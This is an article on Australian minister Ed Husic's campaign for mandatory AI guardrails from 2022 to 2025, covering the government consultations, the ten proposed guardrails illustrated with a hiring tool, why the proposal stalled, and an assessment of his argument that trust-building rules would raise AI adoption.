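# Ed Husic's case for mandatory AI guardrails in Australia

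## 2023: from a warning to business to the claim that voluntary commitments fall short

Ed Husic is an Australian Labor politician who was Minister for Industry and Science from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025 and led the federal government's work on regulating artificial intelligence in that role. He is best known in AI policy for advocating mandatory guardrails, which are legally binding duties, such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if its use could seriously harm people's safety, rights or prospects, such as when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. Husic proposed ten such guardrails in September 2024. His government later dropped them, and he kept pressing for an AI law from the backbench.

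Husic has held the seat of Chifley, in western Sydney, since 2010, and the National Press Club of Australia (2022) notes his long interest in how technology affects jobs and communities. As minister he oversaw science policy and the national science agencies, according to the club's notice for a later address, *Believing in science and acting on science* (2023). His portfolio did not cover every area that AI affected; the Attorney-General, for example, was running the review of the Privacy Act.

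### The rules he inherited

Australia had no law written for AI when Husic took office. The previous government had issued voluntary AI Ethics Principles in 2019, under which AI systems should respect human rights, uphold privacy and leave a human accountable. A few large firms, including the bank NAB and the telecommunications company Telstra, had tried the principles out.

Besides the principles, about ten bodies of general law applied to AI as they did to anything else. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), its reply to the consultation that Husic opened in 2023, lists them, including privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property and anti-discrimination law, and the special rules for medical devices, motor vehicles, airlines and financial services. So an employer whose hiring software turned away women could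 already be breaking the law. But the general laws mostly didn't require anyone to test such software before it was used.

Leaving that sort of precaution to companies is called self-regulation. They set and police their own standards, without legal duties specific to AI. In *An AI balancing act*, the law firm MinterEllison says self-regulation usually takes the form of industry codes of conduct and other voluntary schemes. It also gives the main argument for self-regulation, which is that legislation adapts more slowly and may add to the regulatory burden or stifle innovation.

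The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body, had taken the opposite view in May 2021. Its final report on human rights and technology made 38 recommendations, according to the commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021). In passages later quoted in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, the commission found that ethical frameworks for AI had "limited positive impact in protecting human rights", because there was too often a wide gap between the principles and the way companies built and used their products. The commission wanted to keep the frameworks for guidance where detailed law would be out of place, but not as a substitute for law elsewhere.

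Information Age reported that the Strategic Policy Division of the department Husic would later lead had raised a different complaint during the 2019 consultation on the principles. The division warned that existing law was inadequate for AI and that vagueness would cost money, because developers, operators and the people affected would have to find out their rights through long and uncertain litigation. This argument was about business certainty and did not depend on whether companies behave well.

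Husic was willing to regulate AI before the ChatGPT boom. In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave the *Speech at the launch of the Human Technology Institute at UTS*, the University of Technology Sydney. He knew Ed Santow, one of the people behind the institute, from Santow's time at the Human Rights Commission. Husic recalled that as a shadow minister some five years earlier, he had urged Australia to take a lead on AI ethics. "I'm determined that we go further than ethics principles," he told the audience, and he included "reasonable regulations and standards" in what he meant. During 2023, he changed his view of how long to wait for business to act first.

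### The Press Club warning, March 2023

On 22 March 2023 Husic gave a speech on science policy at the National Press Club in Canberra. During questions, Paul Karp of *The Guardian* asked what the government was doing about harmful uses of AI. Husic answered that a month earlier he had asked the National Science and Technology Council, a panel of eminent scientists, to report on generative AI, which produces text and images. The event's chair, David Crowe, then asked whether a law was inevitable.

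Husic warned in reply that if AI went wrong, the country would see the type of response that had followed "Optus and Medibank", according to *Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*, a transcript published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Optus, a telecommunications company, and Medibank, a health insurer, had suffered major data breaches in 2022, and legislation had quickly followed. Husic said that if businesses did not "get their frameworks right", the community would understandably expect governments to step in, which would lead to an argument over how strict the rules should be. He thought it wiser for firms to plan early and avoid this.

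On this account, business still had the first chance to act and would face legislation if it failed. Husic was also promoting the Responsible AI Network, which the national science agency CSIRO had launched the week before to guide firms in using AI well. Information Age interpreted the network as a hope that a form of industry self-regulation might be enough. But Husic's comparison with the Optus and Medibank data breaches already suggested that it would not be, because the law that followed them came too late for the customers whose data had been taken.

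### The consultation and the example of Robodebt

By 1 June Husic had largely dropped the condition. That day he released the science council's report and a discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". In his release, the department's *Safe and responsible AI*, he presented them as the start of a discussion about "appropriate safeguards". According to the law firm Cornwalls in *Mind the Gap* (2023), the discussion paper was mainly meant to find gaps in existing governance and asked 20 questions, with answers due by 26 July. The paper suggested a risk-based approach, under which obligations rise with the harm a use of AI could do. It classed uses as high-risk if their effects might be "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", such as surgical robots and self-driving cars.

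Husic said it was plainly part of a government's job to see the danger and start "putting curbs in place", as Jose (2023) reported in *Australia says tougher laws needed on artificial intelligence*. He conceded that there were gaps in copyright, privacy and consumer law. Asked about outright bans, he told reporters the government would examine them where there was a "clear high risk", according to the news agency AAP.

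On launch day, the breakfast television host David Koch raised with Husic a declaration that leading AI researchers and executives had made two days earlier, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Koch asked him what AI could do. In the department's *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic answered by talking about Robodebt, which had already happened.

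Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme run by the previous federal government. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported and sent a debt notice if the two did not match. People with irregular work received bills for money they did not owe. The calculation followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the sense that ChatGPT is.

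Husic knew that Robodebt was an awkward example. He had said at the Press Club that the technology worked as designed and that the "processes of Government" had let people down, because officials had not thought through the consequences or given frightened people a way to reach someone who could help. On that account, Robodebt is good evidence for human oversight of automated decisions, whatever software is used, but much weaker evidence against self-regulation, because a government was at fault and no company had broken a promise. The averaging was also already unlawful, so the problem was not a lack of law. But existing statutes did not stop it in time, which does support Husic's case. The Australian Government later concluded from the consultation that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur".

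### Altman's offer and the end of "self-regulation"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, met Husic at Parliament in June, while the consultation was open. Husic said in the department's *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business* that Altman admitted he would not trust ChatGPT all the time and said he was prepared to work with governments on regulation. Husic asked that Australian scientists be able to engage with OpenAI and understand its models, particularly before new generations came out, and Altman agreed. Cyber Daily reported in *Government mulls labelling on AI content* that the two also discussed mandatory labels on AI-generated content.

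Aiken asked Husic how he weighed Altman's call for regulation against Altman's interest in OpenAI. Husic called it "a very valid point" and said that government would listen to industry but had to make the decision itself. He wanted "modern laws for modern technology". With the European Union's AI Act on its way, he told How, in *Husic wants AI regulation 'fit for Australian purpose'*, that Australia's rules should suit Australia. The access that Altman had promised was also a voluntary commitment, and Husic had no AI law to enforce it.

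In August Husic stopped making his warning conditional and told the ABC, the national broadcaster, "I think the era of self-regulation is over." The University of Technology Sydney (2023) quoted the remark together with his caveats that regulation should deal with "high-risk elements" and that the balance had to be right. Brookes reported in *Trust and adoption will fulfill AI's productivity promise* that, around the time the submissions came out, Husic was still weighing a risk-based scheme against one based on principles. The article was about a speech in which he also linked public trust to productivity.

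### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Husic attended with Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, and signed the Bletchley Declaration for Australia alongside 27 other countries and the European Union. He said in the release *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that safety and ethics should be built in and "not a bolt-on feature down the track".

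When Sabra Lane of the ABC pointed out that the declaration contained no policy goals, Husic replied that governments rarely met to talk about regulating technology at all, and that the summit confirmed what he had said about the end of self-regulation (the department's *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*). He gave the summit too much credit, since the declaration put no duty on any company and its signatories endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate governance approach", as Information Age noted. President Biden's executive order of the same week, which Husic also cited, was stronger evidence because it required developers of potentially dangerous models to share their safety tests with the US government.

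He then said, "We've had broad agreement that voluntary commitments won't be enough." He was referring to his own consultation in Australia, not to the governments gathered at Bletchley. It had drawn more than 500 submissions, with a wide range of views across the AI industry, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). The government's own summary, published two months later, supports his claim. Submissions broadly agreed that companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, by amendment or official guidance, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. People who respond to a government paper on AI safety are not a representative sample of the public, and the government that wrote the summary wanted to act. Still, even industry groups, which had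 an obvious reason to defend voluntary schemes, preferred an approach based on law.

Husic told Lane that governments also broadly accepted that AI needed much more safety testing and auditing, and that companies could not be left, "as it's been described", to "mark their own homework". This is his most direct argument against self-regulation, because a developer that alone tests its product and reads the results has an interest in the product passing. At a press conference with Marles, recorded in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), he said he did not want companies to set all the rules. He wanted civil society to test and push their thinking, and governments to set a regulatory framework that gave people reason to trust the technology.

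### Disinformation before robots

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. Husic's own worries were more immediate. He said at the press conference that he was "not worried about robots taking over" but was worried that AI-generated disinformation might take over.

Husic had been giving his reasons since June. He told The Conversation that a convincing fake could not only mislead viewers but also provoke a response from the authorities, or create a climate that forced governments into decisions on false grounds. When Aiken raised the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which had set off a sell-off in US shares that May, Husic treated it as a commercial example of the same problem. He raised automated decisions as well as disinformation. In London he asked what would happen when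 a system working from biased data decided who got health care or health insurance, and what AI would do to workers and their jobs.

Husic took the larger danger seriously. People in the Australian consultations had asked him what "handbrake" would stop a technology that was working against their interests, and he thought the question was fair. He had told Aiken that he aimed to "not be an evangelist and not catastrophise", and he usually paired his warnings with benefits of AI such as bushfire prediction, faster vaccines or better bionic ears.

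Some thought this ranking left out too much. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, objected in its submission that the discussion paper did not acknowledge or address the new risks to public safety from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The institute also doubted that the paper's risk-based approach would aim controls at the dangers of each application. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, the advocacy group GAP feared that the government might be disregarding catastrophic and existential risks in pursuit of economic benefit.

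Husic's remedy also suits some of his fears better than others. Duties on companies that use AI in hiring or insurance directly address the worry about automated decisions, but they do little about people who make propaganda with image generators. Labelling might help, though Information Age described the effectiveness of watermarks as very doubtful. The government was addressing misinformation mainly through a separate proposal to give the communications regulator more power over online platforms.

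Lane asked whether Australians would see a law within six months. Husic said only that he hoped to finish the work "in the very near future", and he did not say whether he favoured a European-style system or amendments to existing laws. In its interim response in January 2024, the government undertook to consider mandatory guardrails and both ways of legislating them.

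## 2024 to May 2025: the guardrails he proposed and why they stalled

Husic presented the interim response to reporters in Canberra on 17 January 2024. "The days of self-regulation are gone," he said (transcript, *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*). But most of the immediate measures he announced were voluntary. Industry and government would write a voluntary safety standard and work on voluntary labels for AI-generated material. He also announced a panel of experts to advise on mandatory guardrails.

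When a reporter asked why he was starting with a voluntary standard, Husic said that the risks of AI varied widely. Government could deal with the lower risks quickly by agreeing standards with industry, but uses that threatened people's safety, work or standing before the law needed "red lines that you cannot cross". Later in the same press conference he gave a different reason, saying voluntary standards would come "initially" while the government shaped the binding rules. The standard was therefore either a permanent arrangement for low-risk AI or a stopgap for all AI. By September it looked more like a stopgap, because Husic was offering it to businesses with high-risk uses of AI.

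Reporters also pressed him on speed. One said the European Union had passed its AI Act in December (negotiators had agreed the text, but the final votes came later) and asked whether Australia should already have a draft law. Husic answered that the EU would itself rely on voluntary arrangements until its law took effect, and that Canada was still working on its bill. When another reporter suggested that Australia was waiting to copy everyone else, he said, "No wait and see." He wanted the work done that year but would not name a month because he did not want to constrain the experts. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, described the government as "inching towards" safe and responsible AI. Husic was right that work was starting, but the government took almost eight months to produce a second consultation paper, and the year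 ended without a bill.

Husic accepted that badly designed rules could protect the companies that had moved first, so he had a reason to be careful. A reporter had told him that some large AI companies were relaxed about regulation and that newer rivals accused them of wanting to entrench a monopoly.

### The AI Expert Group

The AI Expert Group first met on 2 February 2024 and had until 30 June to advise the department. Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, named its twelve members, eight of them professors. The group included former human rights commissioner Ed Santow, AI researcher Toby Walsh and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. Husic had said in January that he wanted a balanced group that included people from industry, but his announcement did not identify any member as working for a technology company.

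Bill Simpson Young, the head of the Gradient Institute, was also a member. His institute had complained in 2023 that the government was overlooking the most capable general-purpose models, which the next paper covered at length.

### What counted as high-risk

On 5 September 2024 the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). The department proposed to judge most AI by its intended and foreseeable uses. A company would consider the risk of harm to:

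- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, including through defamation, or something of similar weight
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

A sixth principle covered how severe and widespread the harm would be, which keeps the other five from applying to almost everything. For instance, software that draws up rosters could be high-risk if it ignored workers' caring duties, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not be. Facial recognition may well be high-risk when it decides who gets a government service, but not necessarily when it unlocks a phone.

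The EU and Canada had drawn up lists of high-risk uses instead. The department preferred principles because a list can cover harmless uses and may miss new ones, though it asked for views on both. But under principles, each company has to decide whether the rules apply to it, and a company that wants to avoid them has an incentive to decide that they don't.

The department dealt separately with general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which it defined as models that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes. It argued that no one can foresee all their risks, and that by the time a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed to apply mandatory guardrails to all such models. This was closer to Canada's draft law than to the EU's law, which puts some duties on every general-purpose model and keeps the heaviest for those that pose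 a "systemic risk".

The definition had no minimum size, so it could cover a small model from a university laboratory as well as OpenAI's latest model. The department recognised this problem and asked whether it should use a computation threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The Reserve Bank of Australia was among those who wanted the concept explained. Its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails* raised concerns about the concept but made no specific recommendations.

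### The ten guardrails, applied to a hiring tool

Husic's usual example of high-risk AI was hiring. The department agreed that a service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. It cited a hiring program that Amazon had scrapped because it favoured men. In January, Husic had also cited the British Post Office scandal, which he blamed on an AI model, although the software at fault was an ordinary accounting system.

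Suppose that a software firm builds such a tool and a supermarket chain buys it. The firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The ten guardrails would have required roughly the following of them:

1. Publish an accountability process. Both companies would set out who is responsible for the tool, how they manage data and risk, and how they train their staff.
2. Manage the risks. The firm would look for foreseeable harms, such as marking down women who have taken career breaks, and remove or reduce them. The chain would do the same for its own use of the tool.
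3. Protect the system and govern its data. The firm would have to obtain its training data lawfully, disclose the sources, check for bias and store everything securely.
4. Test the tool and monitor it. The firm would measure its performance before putting it on the market, for example by comparing results for men and women. The chain would watch for new problems once it was in use.
5. Keep a human in control. A recruiter would need to understand the tool's scores and be able to overrule them. No one would have to check every CV as it arrived, provided that someone could review and reverse a decision afterwards.
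6. Tell people about the AI. The chain would inform applicants that AI was helping to decide on their applications. Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound would also have to make their best efforts to mark the output as artificial.
7. Let people challenge the result. A rejected applicant could complain to the chain, which would have to give her enough information to make the complaint meaningful.
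8. Share information along the supply chain. The firm would explain the tool's limitations and data sources to the chain, without giving away trade secrets, and the chain would report failures back.
9. Keep records. Both companies would keep documents such as test results and hand them to the authorities on request. The department was open to lighter paperwork for small businesses.
10. Assess conformity. Before the tool went on the market, someone would have to certify that it met the guardrails, and would repeat the assessment periodically and after any major change.

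This would be a considerable improvement on existing law for the applicant. Under discrimination law alone, a woman rejected by the tool because of her sex may never learn that software made the decision, and she would struggle to prove why it did. Under the guardrails, she would be told about the AI and have somewhere to complain, and a regulator would have a record to examine. The firm would also have to look for the bias before she applied.

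The proposed conformity assessment was weaker than Husic's rhetoric. He had said at Bletchley Park that companies could not be left to mark their own homework, but the department would have let developers carry out the assessment themselves instead of using an outside assessor or a regulator, because Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first. Regulators could still demand the records, so a false certificate would carry some risk of discovery. That risk would depend on the regulator and the penalties, and the department had not decided on either.

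Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to attack their own models in tests to find dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a very advanced model with potentially dangerous abilities would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government. But the guardrails did not apply to end users. A propagandist using a freely available image generator would still have been subject only to existing law, so the proposal did little about disinformation, which Husic had again called his biggest concern in January.

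### Three ways to make them law

The department set out three ways to legislate the guardrails. One was to write them into existing laws, sector by sector, which for the hiring tool might mean changing discrimination and workplace law. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and Parliament could learn as it went. But many existing laws bind the company that uses AI rather than the one that builds it, and only some, such as the law on medical devices, allow checks before a product is sold. So the supermarket chain might gain new duties while the software firm gained none.

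Parliament could also pass a framework law with a single definition of high-risk AI and a single set of guardrails. These would have no force until other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with the powers they already had. Definitions would match across the economy, but those regulators might still have no power over the software firm.

An AI Act, the most centralised option, would bind both companies directly. Either a new regulator or an existing one with wider powers would enforce it, and sector laws would take precedence where they were already as strict. The drawbacks were possible duplication, trouble coordinating the regulators, and the time and money needed to set up an enforcer.

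The department did not recommend any of the three options, though it leaned towards an AI Act in its analysis. It expected sector-by-sector change to make the gaps in the law worse, and thought good drafting could deal with most of the Act's problems. This was rather optimistic, since deciding which of the many existing laws should override the Act would have been a large part of the work.

### The voluntary standard

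The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day, for immediate use by businesses. It also had ten guardrails, and the first nine closely matched the mandatory list. The tenth was for organisations to engage with the people their AI affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The main thing missing was the tenth mandatory guardrail, the duty to demonstrate compliance through a conformity assessment.

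The two lists also had different audiences. The voluntary standard was for every organisation, whatever its level of risk. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*, the first version concentrated on deployers because they made up most of the Australian businesses involved with AI and most needed guidance. It included advice on buying AI, so that a company like the supermarket chain could write the guardrails into its contract with the supplier. This would give the standard some legal force, but only if the customer had enough bargaining power to insist. In October 2025, after Husic had left office, the department replaced the ten guardrails with simpler guidance built on six practices.

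### The evidence that good intentions were not enough

Husic said in his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, held on the day of the release, that around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI but less than a third were following best practice. He wanted to build a "bridge between best intention and best practice". Husic (2024) gave the precise figures in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*: 78 per cent of businesses believed they were implementing AI safely and responsibly, but "in only 29 per cent of ...".

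The figures come from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024*, by the research company Fifth Quadrant. The National AI Centre, part of Husic's own department, sponsored it. In March and April 2024, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 people who had a say in their organisation's AI strategy, using a 15-minute online questionnaire. All of them came from a commercial panel and worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. The survey therefore left out the smallest businesses, and its results do not represent Australian business as a whole.

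The 78 per cent is the average level of agreement with eight flattering statements, such as "Our AI systems are designed to be safe". The 29 per cent is roughly the average take-up of eight practices that Fifth Quadrant paired with those statements. Neither figure is a share of businesses. No one inspected the companies' systems, so the survey could not establish whether any company's belief about itself was "correct".

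About 73 per cent of respondents agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI, but only 30 per cent had set up a way for members of the public to seek redress, which is a contradiction or close to one. While 84 per cent agreed that their systems complied with privacy and security rules, only 31 per cent had reported security vulnerabilities. That gap is not revealing, because a company can obey the rules and have no vulnerability to report.

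The finding that organisations had adopted an average of 12 out of 38 responsible practices is more reliable because it does not depend on the pairing. But not every practice suits every organisation, and about a fifth of the sample had not finished introducing AI. The answers about individual practices are probably the most useful. Only 35 per cent had reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias. Nearly two-thirds used AI from outside vendors, yet only 18 per cent of the whole sample had assessed a vendor's claims about performance. The guardrails were meant for cases such as an employer buying a hiring tool based only on the vendor's claims.

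Fifth Quadrant's survey supports Husic's claim that companies rate their AI more highly than their own answers justify, but it does not show that the remedy has to be a law. If managers mean well but don't know what to do, guidance, which Husic's release called for in its title, might be enough. If they know what to do but find it too expensive, only an obligation is likely to move them. The survey did not test which explanation is right, and it took place before the voluntary standard existed. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) put the average score at 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024, which is too small a change to mean much. The share of organisations in the top group rose from 8 to 12 per cent, which gives supporters of voluntary guidance some encouragement.

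### The stall

Husic left the hardest decisions for later. When reporters asked in September whether companies would face fines and whether the guardrails would be in place the following year, he said he did not want to pre-empt the consultation. He committed only to "some sort of enforceable framework". He did not choose between the three legislative options, and he did not directly answer when asked whether the rules would cover overseas companies, which develop most of the advanced models Australians use.

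The consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, MinterEllison, 2024). It then announced no next steps for some time. In January 2025 Husic said that the government was in "the final stages". Riley, the editorial director of the technology news site InnovationAus, quoted this remark in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* and reported that the government had since "hit pause" on the guardrails because the Trump administration was heading in the opposite direction.

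Husic later gave much the same explanation, and it fits the way the department had made its case. The department had argued that similar rules in similar countries would keep costs down for business and make Australia easier to invest in. It had modelled the duty to disclose training runs on President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. It had based its version of an AI Act on Canada's bill, which lapsed when the Canadian Parliament was prorogued that same month. The EU's law remained, but guardrails meant to align Australia with its partners could now set it apart from the largest of them. An Australian election was also due by May, and the government had no draft bill and little time to pass one.

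Early in the election campaign, Husic said the government would still finish its risk-based model despite the retreat in the United States and Europe, and that the guardrails would be "prioritised" if Labor won, according to InnovationAus' *Husic says AI regulation a priority for re-elected govt*.

Labor won the 3 May 2025 election with a larger majority, and within days Husic lost his place in the ministry. Labor's factions share ministerial posts according to their numbers in Parliament, and in the post-election deal his faction, the New South Wales Right, had to give one up.

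By the time he left, Parliament had not enacted any of the ten guardrails, and his portfolio had produced no binding rule on AI. The binding rules Australia adopted in those years came from other parts of government and were much narrower. The Attorney-General led a law against sexual deepfakes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered an enforceable code that requires search engines to act against AI-generated child abuse and terrorist material.

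## His argument that guardrails would help innovation and productivity

Husic presented the guardrails as economic policy as well as protection. He argued that Australia would gain more from AI if it had binding rules, because people would trust the technology more and so use it more. He made this argument most fully in a 2023 speech to an automation summit in Sydney, and made it again in May 2024 at the *Australian Financial Review*'s first AI summit.

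### From slow productivity to binding rules

The argument has five steps:

1. Australia's productivity is growing too slowly. Husic, in *Unlocking the potential of AI for Australian industry*, said that growth had slowed for twenty years, even as smartphones and search engines changed the way people worked.
2. AI and automation can help. In 2023 he cited research by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that generative AI could automate or assist with up to 44 per cent of the tasks Australian workers do.
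3. Businesses and the public hold back because they don't trust AI. Husic (2024), in *Address at the AFR Artificial Intelligence Summit 2024*, called low community trust a "key handbrake on adoption".
4. Enforceable rules for high-risk uses would raise trust. He followed the handbrake remark by promising to set out options for mandatory guardrails soon.
5. The rules would therefore raise adoption. "If we can address issues of trust, we can increase adoption," he had said in 2023.

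Husic was a little careless with the evidence for slow productivity growth. He told the 2024 summit that Treasury had found growth at its lowest in 60 years, 1.2 per cent a year. In Treasury's *Reigniting productivity growth* (2023), 1.2 per cent is roughly the average over 20 years. The decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. But economists broadly agree that productivity growth has slowed, and his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

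Husic quoted the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which raised a bigger difficulty for his argument. If computers spread for years without a visible gain in productivity, wider use of AI might not produce one quickly either. Husic replied that official statistics miss some of the benefit, and that the rest arrives late because firms first have to train people and reorganise. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that higher adoption would not be enough without the training and reorganisation.

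In 2023 Husic listed weak management skills, cost and complexity as obstacles alongside a lack of trust, and pointed to $17 million for centres to help small and medium-sized businesses use AI. He also had a reason beyond public opinion to expect rules to help. Businesses had told his consultation that uncertainty about AI standards and safety was keeping them from relying on AI services.

### Medicines, airlines and the big AI companies

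Husic responded to the charge that rules stifle innovation in January 2024, saying, "You can still regulate and innovate." He pointed to companies that develop life-saving medicines under very strict regulation, and to airlines that keep getting better and safer under their own rules.

The comparison with medicines shows that strict rules and innovation can coexist, but not that rules would increase the use of AI, as Husic claimed. Medicines are also regulated more strictly than AI would have been under his proposal. A regulator assesses a new prescription drug before it goes on sale, while AI developers could have certified their own systems. If people trust medicines because someone independent has checked them, the guardrails would not have given people the same reason to trust AI.

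Husic thought that most AI was low-risk and that government should largely leave it alone. Jervis-Bardy, in *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on 'risky' artificial intelligence*, quoted him as saying it was "great" if the biotechnology company CSL wanted to speed up drug development with AI, but "an issue" if another firm used AI to hire and fire people. The distinction was sensible, but his department's proposal blurred it by applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The rules would have covered the model behind ChatGPT, for example, even when an office used it for a low-risk task like drafting emails.

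He also argued that companies wanted uniform rules. Some of the biggest generative AI companies had told the Bletchley Park summit that governments would have to set the framework. Husic explained that these companies answer to shareholders and will not take on a burden that their competitors avoid. This is probably his best economic point, because a developer that spends months testing a model loses ground to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a market where everyone tests.

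But the rules would also have to apply to foreign competitors. Joel Delmaire of JobAdder, which makes recruitment software, complained in Information Age that such regulation can put firms that operate internationally at a disadvantage against companies with no such rules in their home market. A law that covered foreign suppliers would remove much of that disadvantage within Australia, but Husic had not said whether his would cover them.

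Husic did not want regulation to entrench the dominance of the companies that had moved first, but compliance has fixed costs that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, wanted the government to simplify the guardrails, which he expected to deter many small and medium-sized businesses.

### The forecasts he cited

Husic's figures for the economic benefits of AI were real estimates, but he often quoted only the highest. In January 2024 he said AI and automation could generate "up to 600 billion a year" for Australia's GDP by 2030, more than a fifth of the country's output at the time. Husic's *An Australian-first AI Plan to boost capability* used the same figure that December. The consulting firm McKinsey had estimated a range of $170 billion to $600 billion, and on other occasions Husic gave the whole range.

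The McKinsey estimate comes from a 2019 report and covers all kinds of automation, including robots. McKinsey's *Generative AI and the future of work in Australia* acknowledges that a lot has changed since then, including the emergence of generative AI.

In September 2024 he turned to a Tech Council estimate for generative AI alone. *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (Husic, 2024) correctly gave it as $45 billion to $115 billion a year by 2030. At a press conference that day, he said that up to $115 billion "could be generated between now and 2030", which sounds like a total for the whole period and so understates the forecast.

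The Tech Council of Australia (2023) had modelled three speeds of AI adoption, worth $45 billion, $75 billion and $115 billion a year. About 70 per cent of the value came from higher labour productivity. The forecast is useful to Husic because it estimates the value of faster adoption, with a move from the slow scenario to the medium one worth an extra $30 billion a year. But it doesn't show whether guardrails would speed adoption up or slow it down.

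The forecasters also had an interest in high estimates. The Tech Council represents technology companies, and Microsoft, which sells generative AI, promoted the report. When OpenAI later claimed that AI could add $115 billion a year, a University of Sydney article (2025) urged careful scrutiny because of the company's commercial interest in Australian regulation. Google forecast $280 billion in 2030. InnovationAus noted that such forecasts differed by hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the definition of AI and the assumed level of adoption.

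### Whether trust drives adoption

Husic relied mainly on a University of Queensland and KPMG survey in which only 40 per cent of Australians trusted the use of AI at work and 35 per cent thought there were enough safeguards. Across the five countries surveyed, more than 80 per cent of people believed AI needed regulation.

These answers are good evidence that the public wanted rules, but weaker evidence that rules would change what people do. Someone can want a law and still distrust AI after Parliament passes it, or distrust AI and use it anyway. To test Husic's claim, researchers would have to compare trust in AI and use of it before and after a law took effect, or between similar places with and without one, and he cited no such comparison in either speech.

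Comparisons between countries suggest that the link is weak, at least for individuals. Australians were the most nervous nationality about AI in a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos, with just under 70 per cent worried, according to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*. Yet they use it about as much as people elsewhere, according to evidence collected in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. Australia was among the top ten countries for ChatGPT traffic per head in March 2024. In a later Ipsos survey, for Google, 49 per cent of Australians had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48 per cent across 21 countries. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index ranked Australia among the least optimistic countries about AI, alongside the United States, which attracts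 by far the most AI investment.

Business adoption supports Husic's argument better, because Australian firms do seem to adopt AI more slowly than firms overseas. But in the first quarter of 2025, 82 per cent of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with fewer than five. Large and small firms work under the same laws and sell to the same wary public, so neither the lack of an AI law nor public distrust can easily explain the gap between them. Differences in money, skills and management are more likely causes.

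Adoption was also growing without binding rules. In a government tracker released in June 2025, more than 40 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses were adopting AI, up from the previous quarter, Information Age reported. So guardrails were not a precondition for adoption, though Husic could reply that it would have risen faster with them. Rules that made developers test their products and disclose their limitations might most help small businesses such as cafés, which don't have the lawyers and technical staff that large companies use to check a vendor's claims.

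It also matters whose trust is lacking. An employer decides whether to use an AI hiring tool, and a job applicant who distrusts it usually has to accept it or not apply. Her distrust is a good reason to protect her, but it does little to hold back adoption. Distrust hinders adoption more where people can refuse, as when a customer avoids a chatbot, but many of those uses are low-risk and would have fallen outside the guardrails. Husic's argument would work there only if rules for high-risk AI improved the reputation of AI in general. That might happen, since a scandal over one system can damage confidence in others, but he offered no evidence for it.

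His point about business certainty has more direct support. The Human Technology Institute and e61's *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025) argues that firms invest less in data, skills and reorganisation when they cannot tell what the rules will be. (Ed Santow, who helped found the institute, had sat on Husic's expert group.) Companies told the Productivity Commission much the same. But one of them, the accounting software firm MYOB, was asking what had happened to the mandatory guardrails. Husic's unfinished proposal had itself become a source of uncertainty, which the government could end by either legislating the guardrails or dropping them.

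### Mealy's objection and the complaint about investment

"We need more people to use AI," Husic said when he released the guardrails, adding that this would take trust. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, asked why in *The government says more people need to use AI systems*. She argued that public distrust was "entirely reasonable", because AI systems made mistakes, users could not verify the results and companies were vague about what they did with people's data. She also warned of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine knows better, which more trust could make worse.

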